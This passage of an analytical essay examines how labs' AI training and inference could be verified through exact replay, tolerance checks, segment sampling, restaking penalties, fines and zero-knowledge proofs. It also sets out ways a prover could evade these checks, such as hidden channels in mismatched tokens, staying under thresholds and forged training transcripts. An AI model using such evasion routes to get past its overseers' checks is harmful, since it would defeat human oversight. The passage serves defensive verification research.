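Exact matching can also reveal some undeclared work. If a lab added extra requests to a batch, the batch size would change, which would usually change the rounding. But some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was processing a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens. An auditor who repeated the work on another type of chip could not have told the batch sizes apart, because changing the chip altered the results as much as changing the batch size did.

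### The upkeep

A commenter on the system overview objected that exact replay has to hold across the framework, the mathematics libraries, the communication between chips, and all the custom code at once, and that any update can break it without anyone noticing. The commenter expected this burden to slow honest and forbidden work alike and drive both to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference software is already deterministic in most cases. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

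Gensyn's experience suggests that the worry about updates is justified. It issues receipts, which are records of a run that others can replay, and warns in its documentation that some receipts from earlier versions may not reproduce under the current one. If the lab only has to record its conditions, it can keep updating its software, but the verifier then has to keep a working copy of every version until the audit is over. The verifier also needs the lab's custom code, which may be a trade secret, and the emulator would need a new model of every new chip and routine. This looks manageable for one inference system, but I suspect the commenter is right about all the training and research jobs in a lab's data centers, and nobody has published a test on that scale.

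### What a tolerance leaves open

The alternative is to accept small differences. TOPLOC does this with a model's internal state, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) does it with the tokens. The model scores every candidate for the next token, then the software adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same random numbers, so only rounding can make their choices differ.

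Suppose the verifier gets a total of 5.30 for "river" and 5.28 for "stream", and the provider's answer has "stream". The gap is 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would suggest a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in tests on three open models. The method almost perfectly separated honest answers from those of a model compressed to 4 bits, in some cases after 300 tokens. A subtler change, compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled honest results from different chips, the method's standard score missed the smallest changes in the largest of the three models, such as a slight increase in the randomness setting. Other ways of combining the gaps,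 or matching the verifier's hardware to the provider's, solved this problem.

The threshold is partly a matter of policy. One honest set-up, which ran the largest model on different inference software, deviated about as much as the 8-bit compression did. The researchers left it out of their main honest group and say users have to decide which differences to accept. A lab and an auditor would have to negotiate the threshold, and every deviation below it would pass.

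Because the test averages over thousands of tokens, it suits a buyer who suspects a provider of using a cheaper model all the time. It would be little help to an auditor who wants to know whether a lab altered one particular answer, whereas an exact match settles that question for each answer separately.

A lab could still hide information in the 2% of tokens that do not match. If it could choose freely between two tokens at each of those positions, a million tokens could carry about 2.5 kilobytes of hidden information. At two trillion tokens a day, roughly the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, the total would be about 5 gigabytes. This rough calculation shows why Cankaya says that statistical checks can limit a hidden channel without closing it.

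*TAO* (2025) applies the same tolerance to disputes. Its referee also narrows a disagreement to one operation, but accepts any result within an error range calculated for that type of operation, so providers can use their normal software at full speed. This may well be the better choice for a market, since cheating that stays within the range will rarely save much money. However, a state with something to hide might value that leeway more.

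### Who would be the second runner?

In Gensyn's network, a second provider is easy to find because the model and data are available to anyone who takes the job. To repeat a frontier training run, a second provider would need the lab's starting weights, code and full training data, plus a cluster of about the same size for about the same time.

A competing lab has the chips and staff to audit another lab. It could not frame an honest lab, because the referee would reject its false result. But few labs would trust a competitor with everything needed to copy their next model. Two labs that audited each other might also agree to overlook each other's violations, and if both reported the same result, no referee would examine it.

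A regulator has less reason to misuse the secrets, but it would need a frontier-scale cluster, which it would probably have to rent from a cloud company that does business with the labs. Between states, the rival would do the second run, and it is the last party that should receive the weights.

That leaves a small cluster on the lab's premises, trusted by both sides. Harack and colleagues propose running computations that keep the inputs private in a data center that both parties to an agreement have verified. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that a site for evaluating evidence could be as small as three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data center. Three racks could repeat parts of a frontier training run, though not all of it.

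### Checking segments

Gensyn already describes a way to check a job without re-running all of it. One provider does the whole job and commits to a series of saved models. A second provider then re-runs only one interval between two of those models, chosen by public randomness. To deter cheating in the unchecked intervals, Gensyn relies on a penalty much larger than the payment for the job.

Suppose a lab's run takes 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days, and the lab commits to 1,000 intervals of equal length. Re-running all of it would take another million chip-days. If the lab had departed from its declared data or code in 10% of the intervals, re-running 29 intervals chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of revealing it. That would take 29,000 chip-days, or 290 chips for 100 days, if the smaller cluster works as efficiently as the large one.

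If the lab changed only one interval, for instance to plant a hidden behavior in the model, 29 checks would have a 2.9% chance of finding the change, whereas a full second run by an honest party would always expose it.

Re-running sampled segments handles accidental hardware errors better than Verde does. If a stray particle flips one bit on the third day of a run, all the later weights will differ from those of a perfect copy, and Verde's referee would rule against an honest lab. A re-run segment starts from the model the lab saved, so the same error would cause a mismatch only in the segment where it happened.

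The remaining technical difficulty is the parallel layout. A cluster of 290 chips cannot divide the work the same way as one with 10,000, so it would add numbers in a different order unless its software imitated the larger layout. Gensyn promises this for inference, and Cankaya's emulator does something similar for single chips, but neither has been shown to work for a training step spread over thousands of chips. Until someone demonstrates that, an auditor would have to borrow part of the lab's cluster or accept results that match only within a tolerance.

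Verde's dispute procedure would still be useful when a segment failed to match. The lab and the trusted cluster could narrow their disagreement to one operation, and a third party could settle it with a few dozen megabytes of data. This would preferably happen on the premises, since the data may include a slice of the weights. The type of mismatch would also help with the attribution problem. A single wrong product from correct inputs looks like a hardware fault, and the lab could repeat the operation to see whether the error recurred. Undeclared training data would show up as an input that matches nothing the lab had committed to, which would be much harder to attribute to a hardware fault.

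## Slashing in restaking networks, and fines for labs and states

Checking a few segments of a training run deters cheating in the others only if the penalty is large enough. A network usually takes the penalty from the provider's deposit, called its stake, but a new network may have trouble attracting large deposits. Restaking lets the new network use deposits that people have already made elsewhere.

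Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain, requires the operators who confirm its transactions to deposit its currency, ether. In restaking, the owner pledges this deposit again to back another service, which may also confiscate part of it, a penalty called slashing. EigenLayer, a restaking network developed by the company Eigen Labs, introduced slashing on 17 April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17*. Withdrawals take 14 days, according to EigenCloud's *Slashing on Mainnet is Coming Soon*, and a service can still slash the deposit during that time. This delay makes it harder for a provider to cheat and then leave with its deposit.

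An operator caught cheating may lose its fees and customers while its backers lose the deposit. Most owners delegate their stake to an operator who runs the machines, which is why EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* counts more than 80,000 staking addresses but only about 2,000 operators. A commenter on EigenLayer's *[DRAFT] ELIP-016*, a proposal to change the slashing rules, complained that nothing alerts these backers when a service slashes their operator.

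### From a signed receipt to confiscation

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe an inference service that uses restaked deposits:

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, software versions, chip type, settings and random seed.
2. The operator runs the model and signs a receipt containing the hashes of the request and the answer. It encrypts both and posts them, with the receipt, to a public data store.
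3. A challenge window opens. If nobody objects before it closes, the answer stands.
4. If somebody objects, the network draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by their stakes. Each verifier decrypts the request inside a secure enclave, re-runs it, and votes on whether the result is identical in every byte.
5. If at least two-thirds of the votes support the operator, the answer stands. Otherwise the network slashes the operator's stake and replaces the answer with the committee's majority result.

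An EigenAI customer pays for one run of each job, whereas a Verde buyer pays for at least two. EigenAI's network repeats the work only if somebody asks. During the challenge window, a customer or watchdog can also request a cheaper re-run by a small, randomly chosen group of verifiers, but that group cannot slash.

The vote is reliable only if honest machines agree. Alves and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of chip, and all 10,000 runs matched in every bit, but results from two different chip types never matched. Their software changes slowed inference by about 2%, far less than RepOps does, because they require every operator and verifier to use the same chip type.

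A single honest verifier can detect a false answer but can't get the operator slashed. An answer needs two-thirds of the votes to stand, so verifiers with just over a third of the votes can get an honest operator slashed. Alves and colleagues assume that at least two-thirds of the stake behind the verifiers is honest. A state would be unlikely to accept a committee that could fine it if just over a third of the votes were hostile.

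When EigenCloud, Eigen Labs' cloud platform, launched the service in September 2025, it set aside tens of millions of its own tokens as a sign of commitment. The tokens could not yet be slashed, and they were placed with an operator that Eigen Labs ran. Each answer carried a signature, which EigenCloud's *Verify Signature* presents as proof that the model, prompt and output are authentic. The signature shows only that Eigen Labs issued the answer, and a re-run is needed to show which model produced it. Customers of the launch version could test the re-execution, but no one's deposit was at risk.

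### How large the loss has to be

Let *g* be what the prover gains by cheating and *p* the chance that the verifier detects it. A prover that is caught forfeits *g* and also loses *L*. Its expected profit from cheating is

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

so cheating does not pay when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*g*

Alves and colleagues use the same condition. *L* must exceed 99*g* if *p* is 1%, 9*g* if *p* is 10%, and *g* if *p* is 50%.

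This condition is easy to satisfy for cheap inference. If the chance of a check, *p*, is 1%, a provider that saves a tenth of a cent on an answer needs to risk only about ten cents. But Alves and colleagues also want EigenAI to settle prediction markets, where people bet on events and a false ruling could be worth as much as the bets that depend on it. If the ruling moved $10 million, the operator would have to risk $990 million at the same *p*. The losing side would probably demand a re-run, which would raise *p* a great deal, but a lab's violation may have no victim who notices it in time.

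The condition also assumes that the prover gives back its gain if caught. If it keeps the gain, *pL* must exceed *g*. This makes little difference when detection is unlikely. At a 1% chance of detection, the loss must exceed 100*g* instead of 99*g*. When detection is certain, any loss deters a prover that forfeits its gain, but only a loss greater than *g* deters one that keeps it.

### A stake that shrinks

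A provider that answers thousands of queries against the same stake can cheat many times. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that a penalty large enough to deter one act of cheating may be too small to deter repeated cheating.

Suppose a provider stakes $1,000, the network checks 1% of rounds, and each detected cheat costs the provider 20% of its remaining stake. The expected penalty in the first round is 1% of $200, or $2. If a cheaper model saves the provider $2 a round, it gains nothing by cheating once. But after the first slash, the stake is $800 and the expected penalty is $1.60, while the saving is still $2. After ten slashes, the stake is $107 and the expected penalty is 21 cents. The network can take at most $1,000 in total, but the provider's savings can grow without limit.

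In Shang and colleagues' model, a round is one day, and the provider keeps the saving even when caught. A discount factor δ gives the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. It is below 1 mainly because the provider may have left the network by then. If α is the share of the stake that each slash removes and *S* the initial stake, a provider that always cheats makes no profit only if

*p*α*S* ≥ *g* × (1 + δ*p*α/(1 − δ))

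Without the bracket, this is the one-shot condition. With *p* = 1%, α = 20% and δ = 0.95, the bracket adds 3.8% to the required stake, and the addition grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The researchers use values of δ between 0.92 and 0.98. But they estimate that 0.5% to 1.5% of operators leave each day, which implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995 and would raise the addition to between 13% and 39%.

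The algebra is sound, but the practical claim looks weaker. Shang and colleagues report that cheating would raise a provider's income by 1.5% to 8% on three networks, including EigenAI. They calculate that a network with the settings they assign to EigenAI needs a stake of about 130 times the reward for one round, and they put actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward. At those stakes, even repeated cheating would lose money. Alves and colleagues leave the audit rate and the size of the penalty to a later vote. The result seems to matter mainly for networks that keep stakes close to the minimum.

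Expelling providers whose stake falls below a floor does not help much, because a provider would have to be caught cheating between 9 and 44 times before its stake fell that low. Confiscating the whole stake at the first offense works, because the provider also loses all its future income. By the same algebra, a partial slash followed by expulsion would also work, provided the expelled provider could not return under a new name. Both penalties would be very harsh on an honest provider with a faulty machine.

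Shang and colleagues propose three changes instead. A suspicion score raises the audit rate for providers whose outputs, response times or disagreements with other providers look unusual. The share of the stake at risk rises with the provider's record, from 20% up to 50% in the suggested settings. A departing provider's stake can still be slashed for 200 rounds, in shrinking amounts.

The suspicion score works only if cheating leaves a detectable trace. To measure this, the researchers replaced three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, with compressed or smaller versions, testing nine pairs in all. The signal rose fastest at low rates of cheating. With one compressed substitute, cheating on a tenth of the queries produced about 15% of the signal produced by cheating on all of them. However, the researchers used prompts built from templates and did not test a substitute designed to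 imitate the original.

In simulations with deliberately weak starting penalties, the changes cut the profit from cheating by 31% to 54% but didn't remove it. When each slash took at least 30% of the stake, the best steady strategy tested was no longer profitable.

Because suspicious providers get extra audits, the network can audit the others less often. In one calculation, which assumed a stake worth less than a third of one round's reward, the baseline audit rate fell from 37% to 14.5%. Shang and colleagues find that this trade-off disappears when the stake is about 120 times the reward.

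Their guarantee covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate above a chosen threshold, which is 10% in the suggested settings. A lab that falsified one record in a million would be far below that threshold.

### What a lab could lose today

Suppose a lab could earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model before finishing a required safety test. To be deterred, the lab must stand to lose more than $99 billion if the chance of detection is 1%, or more than $9 billion if it is 10%.

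The largest penalties available are in the European Union. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists grounds that include giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model for evaluation. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.

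American penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53, a transparency law for large AI developers, took effect on 1 January 2026 and caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The table shows how likely detection must be for each maximum penalty to deter a violation worth $1 billion to the violator. One euro is counted as one dollar.

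| Law and lab | Maximum penalty | Chance needed if the lab forfeits the gain | Chance needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Alphabet | €9 billion | 10% | 11% |
| EU AI Act, lab with a turnover of $40 billion | $1.2 billion | 45% | 83% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 99.7% | No chance is high enough |
| SB 53, or RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 99.9% | No chance is high enough |

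A prosecutor could count several violations, but matching the gain would take 1,000 fines at the Californian maximum. A fine also leaves the lab with whatever it earned from the early release. The Next Web reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market, which would take away part of the gain.

These are maximum penalties, and a lab would expect less. If the regulator has a 50% chance of detecting a violation but punishes only a fifth of those it detects, the chance of punishment is 10%, and the loss needed to deter a violation rises from an amount equal to the gain to nine times the gain.

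Slashing leaves an operator with less stake to lose after each offense. A fine based on turnover doesn't shrink this way, because the lab still has most of its turnover the next year. The lab may have less reputation to lose, however, since another scandal does less harm to a company already known for false records.

Better checks would often achieve more than larger fines. If 1% of the records are false, 300 spot checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a loss of $53 million is enough to deter a lab that also forfeits its gain when caught. If one record in a million is false, the same checks have a 0.03% chance, and the loss would have to be over $3 trillion, more than 300 times the largest fine in the table.

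### Bonds, licenses and personal liability

A regulator could ask a lab for a deposit, as networks do. The lab would place a bond with a bank or insurer before a large training run and get it back after the audit. The regulator would then not have to sue to collect a fine. To deter a $1 billion gain at a 10% chance of detection, the bond would have to be $9 billion. At 5% interest, tying up that sum would cost the lab $450 million a year, which a large company could bear more easily than a small one. If the regulator drew on the bond, it should make the lab refill it before resuming work, because otherwise the lab would have less to lose from another violation.

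Losing a license resembles expulsion from a network because it costs the lab its future income, which for a successful lab is worth far more than any fine in the table. But hospitals, companies and government departments may depend on the lab's models by then, so the lab may doubt that a regulator would revoke its license. It would be easier for the regulator to suspend the lab's right to release new models while the old ones stay in service.

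Shareholders pay a lab's fine, much as backers pay an operator's in restaking, while the executive who ordered the early release may keep a bonus. Personal liability addresses this problem. American law allows up to 20 years in prison for an executive who willfully certifies a false financial report. Legislators could extend this liability to the records a lab gives its auditors, such as a signed account of its chip-hours. That might also raise the chance of detection, because an employee asked to sign a false record has a strong reason to refuse or report it. But the liability would apply only to people who knew a record was false, so executives would have a reason to avoid finding out.

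A ban on government contracts costs a lab only its revenue from governments. If that is 5% of its total revenue, the ban may deter it less than losing one large private customer would.

Bankruptcy limits all the financial penalties, because a lab with $500 million in assets can lose at most that much. To deter it from taking a $1 billion gain, the regulator would need a 67% chance of detection. Financial penalties deter a lab least when it is running out of money, which is also when it has the most to gain from an early release. A bond helps if the lab paid it in while still solvent.

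The deterrence condition also compares the prover's gain with the prover's loss, and leaves out the harm to everybody else. A buyer who receives a false answer can ask for a refund, but confiscating a lab's money won't undo a deadly epidemic that its model helped somebody cause. The threat of a fine does little to stop a lab from skipping a test if it wrongly believes its model is safe, because it doesn't expect a disaster that would draw attention to the skipped test. Where the harm would be irreversible, a regulator has to check the model before release and be able to block the release.

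### When the prover is a state

No court can seize a deposit that a state refuses to hand over. Two rival states could each deposit money in a third country, but each would have to trust that country's government to resist pressure from the other. Probably no deposit would be large enough to deter a state from pursuing a lasting military lead.

Instead, a state that cheats mainly risks losing the agreement itself. If its rival catches it and withdraws, the state loses the benefit of the rival's restraint in all later years. When detection ends the agreement in this way, a more patient state has more to lose by cheating. This is the opposite of Shang and colleagues' result, because a slashed provider in their model stays in business, which makes cheating more attractive to patient providers.

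Sanctions and export controls, such as those on chips, add to the loss *L* only if the violator believes its rival will bear the cost of imposing them.

Matching action works differently, because it reduces the gain from a violation. If one state starts a forbidden training run and its rival responds with one of its own, neither ends up ahead, though both are worse off than under the agreement. This depends on early detection. Suppose each state would need six months to complete its run. The violator's lead is about a week if inspectors discover its run in the first week, but six months if they discover it on the last day, and a six-month lead may be all the violator wanted.

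Fairly reliable checks might therefore deter a state even without a deposit, as the covert adversary model assumes. However, all of its rival's possible responses would also hurt the rival, and some can't be undone, so the rival has to be sure there was a violation before choosing one.

### Fault or violation?

A mismatch shows that two computations differ, but the reason may be innocent. Alves and colleagues saw mismatches during testing that came from faulty memory. They now require error-correcting memory, which reduces such faults but can't rule out every kind of hardware failure, so their claim that the network will never penalize an honest operator is too strong.

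Automatic penalties have already hit operators for what seem to be mistakes. In September 2025, Ethereum slashed 39 validators (accounts with deposits that confirm its transactions) linked to the SSV Network, a service that splits each validator's work among several operators. Cryptonewz (2025) reported that SSV's founder blamed problems with the operators' infrastructure. Prime Intellect, as described earlier, counted all 37 slashes in its later run as false positives.

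An auditor can learn more from the number of mismatches than from any single one. Suppose faults spoil one in every 10,000 honest records, and an auditor checks 10,000. An honest lab should expect one mismatch, while a lab that has also falsified 0.1% of its records should expect 11. An auditor who punished the first mismatch would have a 63% chance of punishing the honest lab. If the auditor punished only after five mismatches, that chance would fall to about 0.4%, and the chance of catching the dishonest lab would still be over 98%.

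These figures assume that faults occur independently, but one bad software update could cause hundreds of innocent mismatches in a day. Ethereum treats such a cluster as a sign of danger. eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains that a validator's penalty grows with the amount of stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own offense. Applied to a lab, this rule would often punish accidents more heavily than cheating, because a sudden cluster suggests a faulty update, while a careful cheat would probably falsify only a few records.

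A lab that knew the threshold could also keep its mismatches below it. The auditor should therefore ask for an explanation of every mismatch, even if it takes several to justify a penalty. A prover that plans to cheat also benefits from unreliable equipment, because every ordinary fault makes its excuses more believable. An agreement could set a maximum fault rate and treat exceeding it as a breach in itself.

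### Investigating before punishing

EigenLayer has moved away from instant confiscation. Its rules let a service slash operators for any reason, even one that nobody can prove on the ledger, according to EigenCloud's documentation. When the confiscated money went to another party, the transfer could happen immediately, so an attacker who took over a service could have slashed honest operators and collected their stakes. EigenLayer proposed a seven-day delay before the money leaves the system, during which a group of key holders can stop the transfer. The network's council approved the change in June 2026, after what *Protocol Council Evaluation* (mcurtis, 2026) calls "recent high profile security incidents".

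Seven days may be enough to notice a stolen key. An auditor who has to tell a fault from a violation needs a longer procedure, in which each step costs more and exposes more of the prover's secrets than the one before:

1. Repeat the computation on another machine of the same type. If the result now matches the lab's record, the fault was probably in the auditor's first run.
2. Let the lab repeat its own computation, compare error logs and software versions, and use a dispute procedure such as Verde's to find the first operation that differs.
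3. Check more records from the same machines, dates and project.
4. Ask the prover for an explanation by a fixed date, with access to the original logs and the staff responsible.
5. Give the findings to a panel that both sides appointed in advance, which decides whether there was a violation.

Most mismatches should be resolved at the first or second step. If the agreement says beforehand what the prover must show, a refusal to complete a step gives the verifier a different kind of evidence. Otherwise, the prover can claim that it is protecting trade or military secrets, which may be true.

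Nuclear inspection also works in stages, which can be slow. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency report a suspected breach to their director general, who informs the agency's board. The board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the board did not refer the case until February 2006. A lab could train several generations of models in those three and a half years.

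Responses that do little damage after a false alarm can still be automatic. A mismatch could immediately freeze the relevant logs and raise the sampling rate, much as Shang and colleagues' suspicion score does, without taking anyone's money. Pausing the disputed work is more expensive. For a run on 100,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour, a pause would cost about $4.8 million a day, so the parties would need to agree in advance how long it could last and who would pay if the lab turned out to be honest.

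## Shavit's training logs and their successors: checking a frontier training run

To investigate a disputed training run, an auditor needs records that the lab could not have made up afterwards. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the chips should keep some of these records themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Governments would use them to detect large training runs that break a rule, such as a limit on computation or a ban on certain data. The proposal has three parts:

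1. **On the chip.** At random moments, about once every ten days, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the model weights in the chip's memory to the lab's storage. It keeps a hash of the copy where only the firmware can write.
2. **In the data center.** The lab keeps a training transcript, which consists of the settings and random seed, the data in the order of use, and checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way).
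3. **In the supply chain.** Governments track every specialized AI chip from the factory to its owner, so that inspectors know which chips a lab has.

An inspector picks chips at random from this directory, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the lab must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that led to them. A chip holds millions of weights or more, and two different runs would practically never produce the same ones, so a hash ties the chip to a particular run. The inspector then re-runs parts of the transcript to see whether it is genuine, and checks whether the run it describes followed the rule.

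The snapshots have to come at random moments. If the lab knew the schedule, it could load harmless weights just before each one.

### How many chips to inspect

The number of inspections follows from the spot-check formula. Suppose a forbidden run needs *H* operations and takes *T* days, and the lab owns *C* chips that can each do *a* operations a day. If each chip saves *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run is

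*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

The first factor is the share of the lab's chips that the run needs. The second is the chance that one of those chips saved at least one snapshot. To find evidence with probability *p*, inspectors must check

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*)

chips every *T* days.

A lab could break a limit of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, by training a model with twice that many. Only snapshots from the second half would count as evidence, because until then the lab could still have stopped within the limit. Completing that half in 30 days would take about 14,700 Nvidia H100 chips at the speed Shavit assumes. If the lab owns 100,000 chips, a random chip has a 14.7% chance of having taken part, and a chip that took part has a 95% chance of having saved a snapshot, so *q* is 13.9%. Sixteen inspections a month would have a 91% chance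 of finding evidence.

Smaller runs are much harder to find. Shavit calculates that inspectors would need about 60 inspections a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations at a lab with 100,000 chips. They would need 24,300 for the same chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 1/400 as much computation. Spreading a run over more time and fewer chips hardly helps the lab hide it, because inspectors have more months to find each chip.

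Several companies could also split a forbidden training run so that each used only a few of its own chips. To catch this, Shavit proposes sampling all the chips in the world as if they had one owner. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, finding a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

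The arithmetic works only if the firmware on each chip keeps accurate records. Shavit accepts that a lab with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. The firmware also can't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate models, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary features. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still counted these among the unsolved problems of on-chip monitoring, and most later designs move the records off the chip.

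### Forged transcripts

A hash from a chip is of little use if the lab can invent a transcript to match it. Re-running every transcript in full would expose a fake, but a government would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. Shavit instead turned to *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a method for showing who trained a model. The verifier re-runs the training between a few pairs of neighboring checkpoints, as in Gensyn's segment checks, but here the result only has to be close to the recorded one.

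Proof-of-learning is designed to catch a thief who has a finished model and wants to claim it without paying for the training. A forged transcript is no use to the thief if it costs more than honest training. A lab under audit did the training, so it knows the true transcript and can draw on it when forging another. It may also be willing to spend as much on hiding a forbidden run as it spent on training.

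The original method was weak even against thieves. Later researchers forged transcripts that passed its tests, largely because a forger had too much freedom to choose the starting weights and the data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a stricter goal, called proof-of-training-data. With high probability, the lab should pass the verifier's tests if it reports the true data and fail them otherwise. The transcript must therefore be faithful (the data and settings really lead to the checkpoints) and unique (the lab cannot find a second set of data that leads to the same model).

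To make transcripts unique, Choi and colleagues require the lab to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Known forgeries depend on choosing data that push the weights in a particular direction at a particular moment, and a forger can't control which data arrive when if the order is random.

To test whether a transcript is faithful, they use a quirk of training. For a short time, a model predicts the passages it has just trained on unusually well. Their measure is

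memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on this passage

where loss is a number that rises as predictions get worse. If the average loss on unseen text is 3.0 and the loss on a passage is 2.8, the memorization score is 0.2. In tests on GPT-2 and on models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters, the score was on average highest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the passage, and then declined. A made-up checkpoint should not show this peak.

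The same measure gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the lab skipped. The verifier measures how much each passage's score rises between two checkpoints, and finds the threshold that 10% of unseen passages fall below. If the lab had skipped all the declared data, about 10% of those passages would fall below it too. If only 2% do, the lab can have skipped at most about 20% of the data.

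These tests can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of a training run, which is little enough to apply them to every segment. Choi and colleagues present them as heuristics and don't claim they will stop every future forgery. The tests are also unlikely to detect a few changed passages, and the verifier needs to see both the data and the weights.

### Closing the remaining gaps

Baker and colleagues combine partial re-execution with a longer list of constraints that a genuine transcript should satisfy. One is meant to catch training code that contains a trick to make a replay give the expected answer. They suggest requiring the code to use separate functions to calculate the loss, work out how to adjust each weight, and make the adjustment. The verifier can then replace one of these functions with its own version and check whether the result stays the same.

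Some constraints apply to the whole transcript. If a lab pieces a transcript together from several runs, it is false only where the pieces join, and re-running a random segment will usually miss those points. Tests that take little compute, such as the memorization test, are more likely to find them because they can be run on every segment. Values that a chip or a network tap logged independently should also reappear in the re-run.

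Compute accounting may also limit a lab's ability to forge a training log. Shavit worried about a lab that would use more compute on a forgery than on the original run. If the accounting shows what all the lab's chips were doing, the lab may have no spare capacity for that. But compute accounting relies on accurate declarations, so a lab that found a way to inflate its declared work could weaken both the accounting and the check on its training log.

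Baker and colleagues say that it is unclear which constraints would be enough and that experiments have been limited. Random data order also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training.

To protect the lab's secrets, Shavit's procedure at first gives inspectors only hashes of its data and weights. The lab then brings the data and weights themselves to a small trusted cluster with no outside connection. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, runs the tests, and reports only whether the transcript passed. Shavit warns that keeping such a cluster compatible with every lab's training software could be difficult.

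### A prototype that replays one step in a hundred

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) presents a working system of this kind. The system is for academic research, where readers often can't tell whether a model was trained on the test questions. At every step, the software records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue training. It then replays a random 1% of the steps on the trainer's own machine while the run continues.

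Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the software first multiplies them by a fixed matrix to condense them into fewer numbers. To change the weights without changing this summary, a trainer would have to alter many of them at once, and a replay would be more likely to reveal a change that large. With a 1% replay rate, a single false step would usually go unnoticed.

The system made training a 2-billion-parameter model on two chips take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. It almost always detected data being inserted, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research had found large enough to poison a model. An attack that tried to change a 100-million-parameter model without altering the fingerprint failed.

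The weak point is that the check runs on the trainer's own machine. The fast version relies on a scrambled program there to sign the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy or alter this program. That may be reasonable for a research group submitting to a leaderboard, but a frontier lab would have experts and months to take the program apart, and a state would also have intelligence services. Liu and Sharma suggest a cryptographic proof as a stronger replacement, but the speeds they measured are for the scrambled program.

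### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for both the trusted cluster and the trusted program. The lab does the computation on its own machines and gives the auditor a small file that shows that the computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it. To create the file, software turns the computation into a long list of equations, called constraints, that all hold only if every step is right. The lab then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy the constraints, without disclosing the numbers.

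*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides such proofs into proofs of inference, of training steps, and of properties of the training. Training steps are especially hard to prove because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, training is long, often random, and far more complex than inference, and each step depends on the state left by the previous one.

Earlier proof systems were slow. zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed a text once, and Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition model. In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times. A $100 million run would then cost $50 trillion.

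*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving a finished model's test score instead of its training. The lab commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the model's score on them. On 512-token texts, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check the proof in less than half a second.

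Such a proof can show that the lab didn't adjust the model to the test. But it applies to a copy of the model whose weights have been converted to whole numbers, and that copy may behave slightly differently from the version customers use. The proof also doesn't show which data or how much computation went into training, so an auditor needs other evidence to check a rule about training.

### Commit, record, challenge

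In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check a frontier run with zero-knowledge proofs at an affordable price. It applies to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from ordinary text and other data. The steps are:

1. Before training, the lab publishes one hash that covers the model's architecture and training procedure, the data, and the starting weights.
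2. The auditor picks random items from the committed data. The lab runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During training, the lab publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model, at every step. For Llama 3.1 405B, with its 126 layers, that makes 756 roots per step. Each step's record also includes a hash of the one before.
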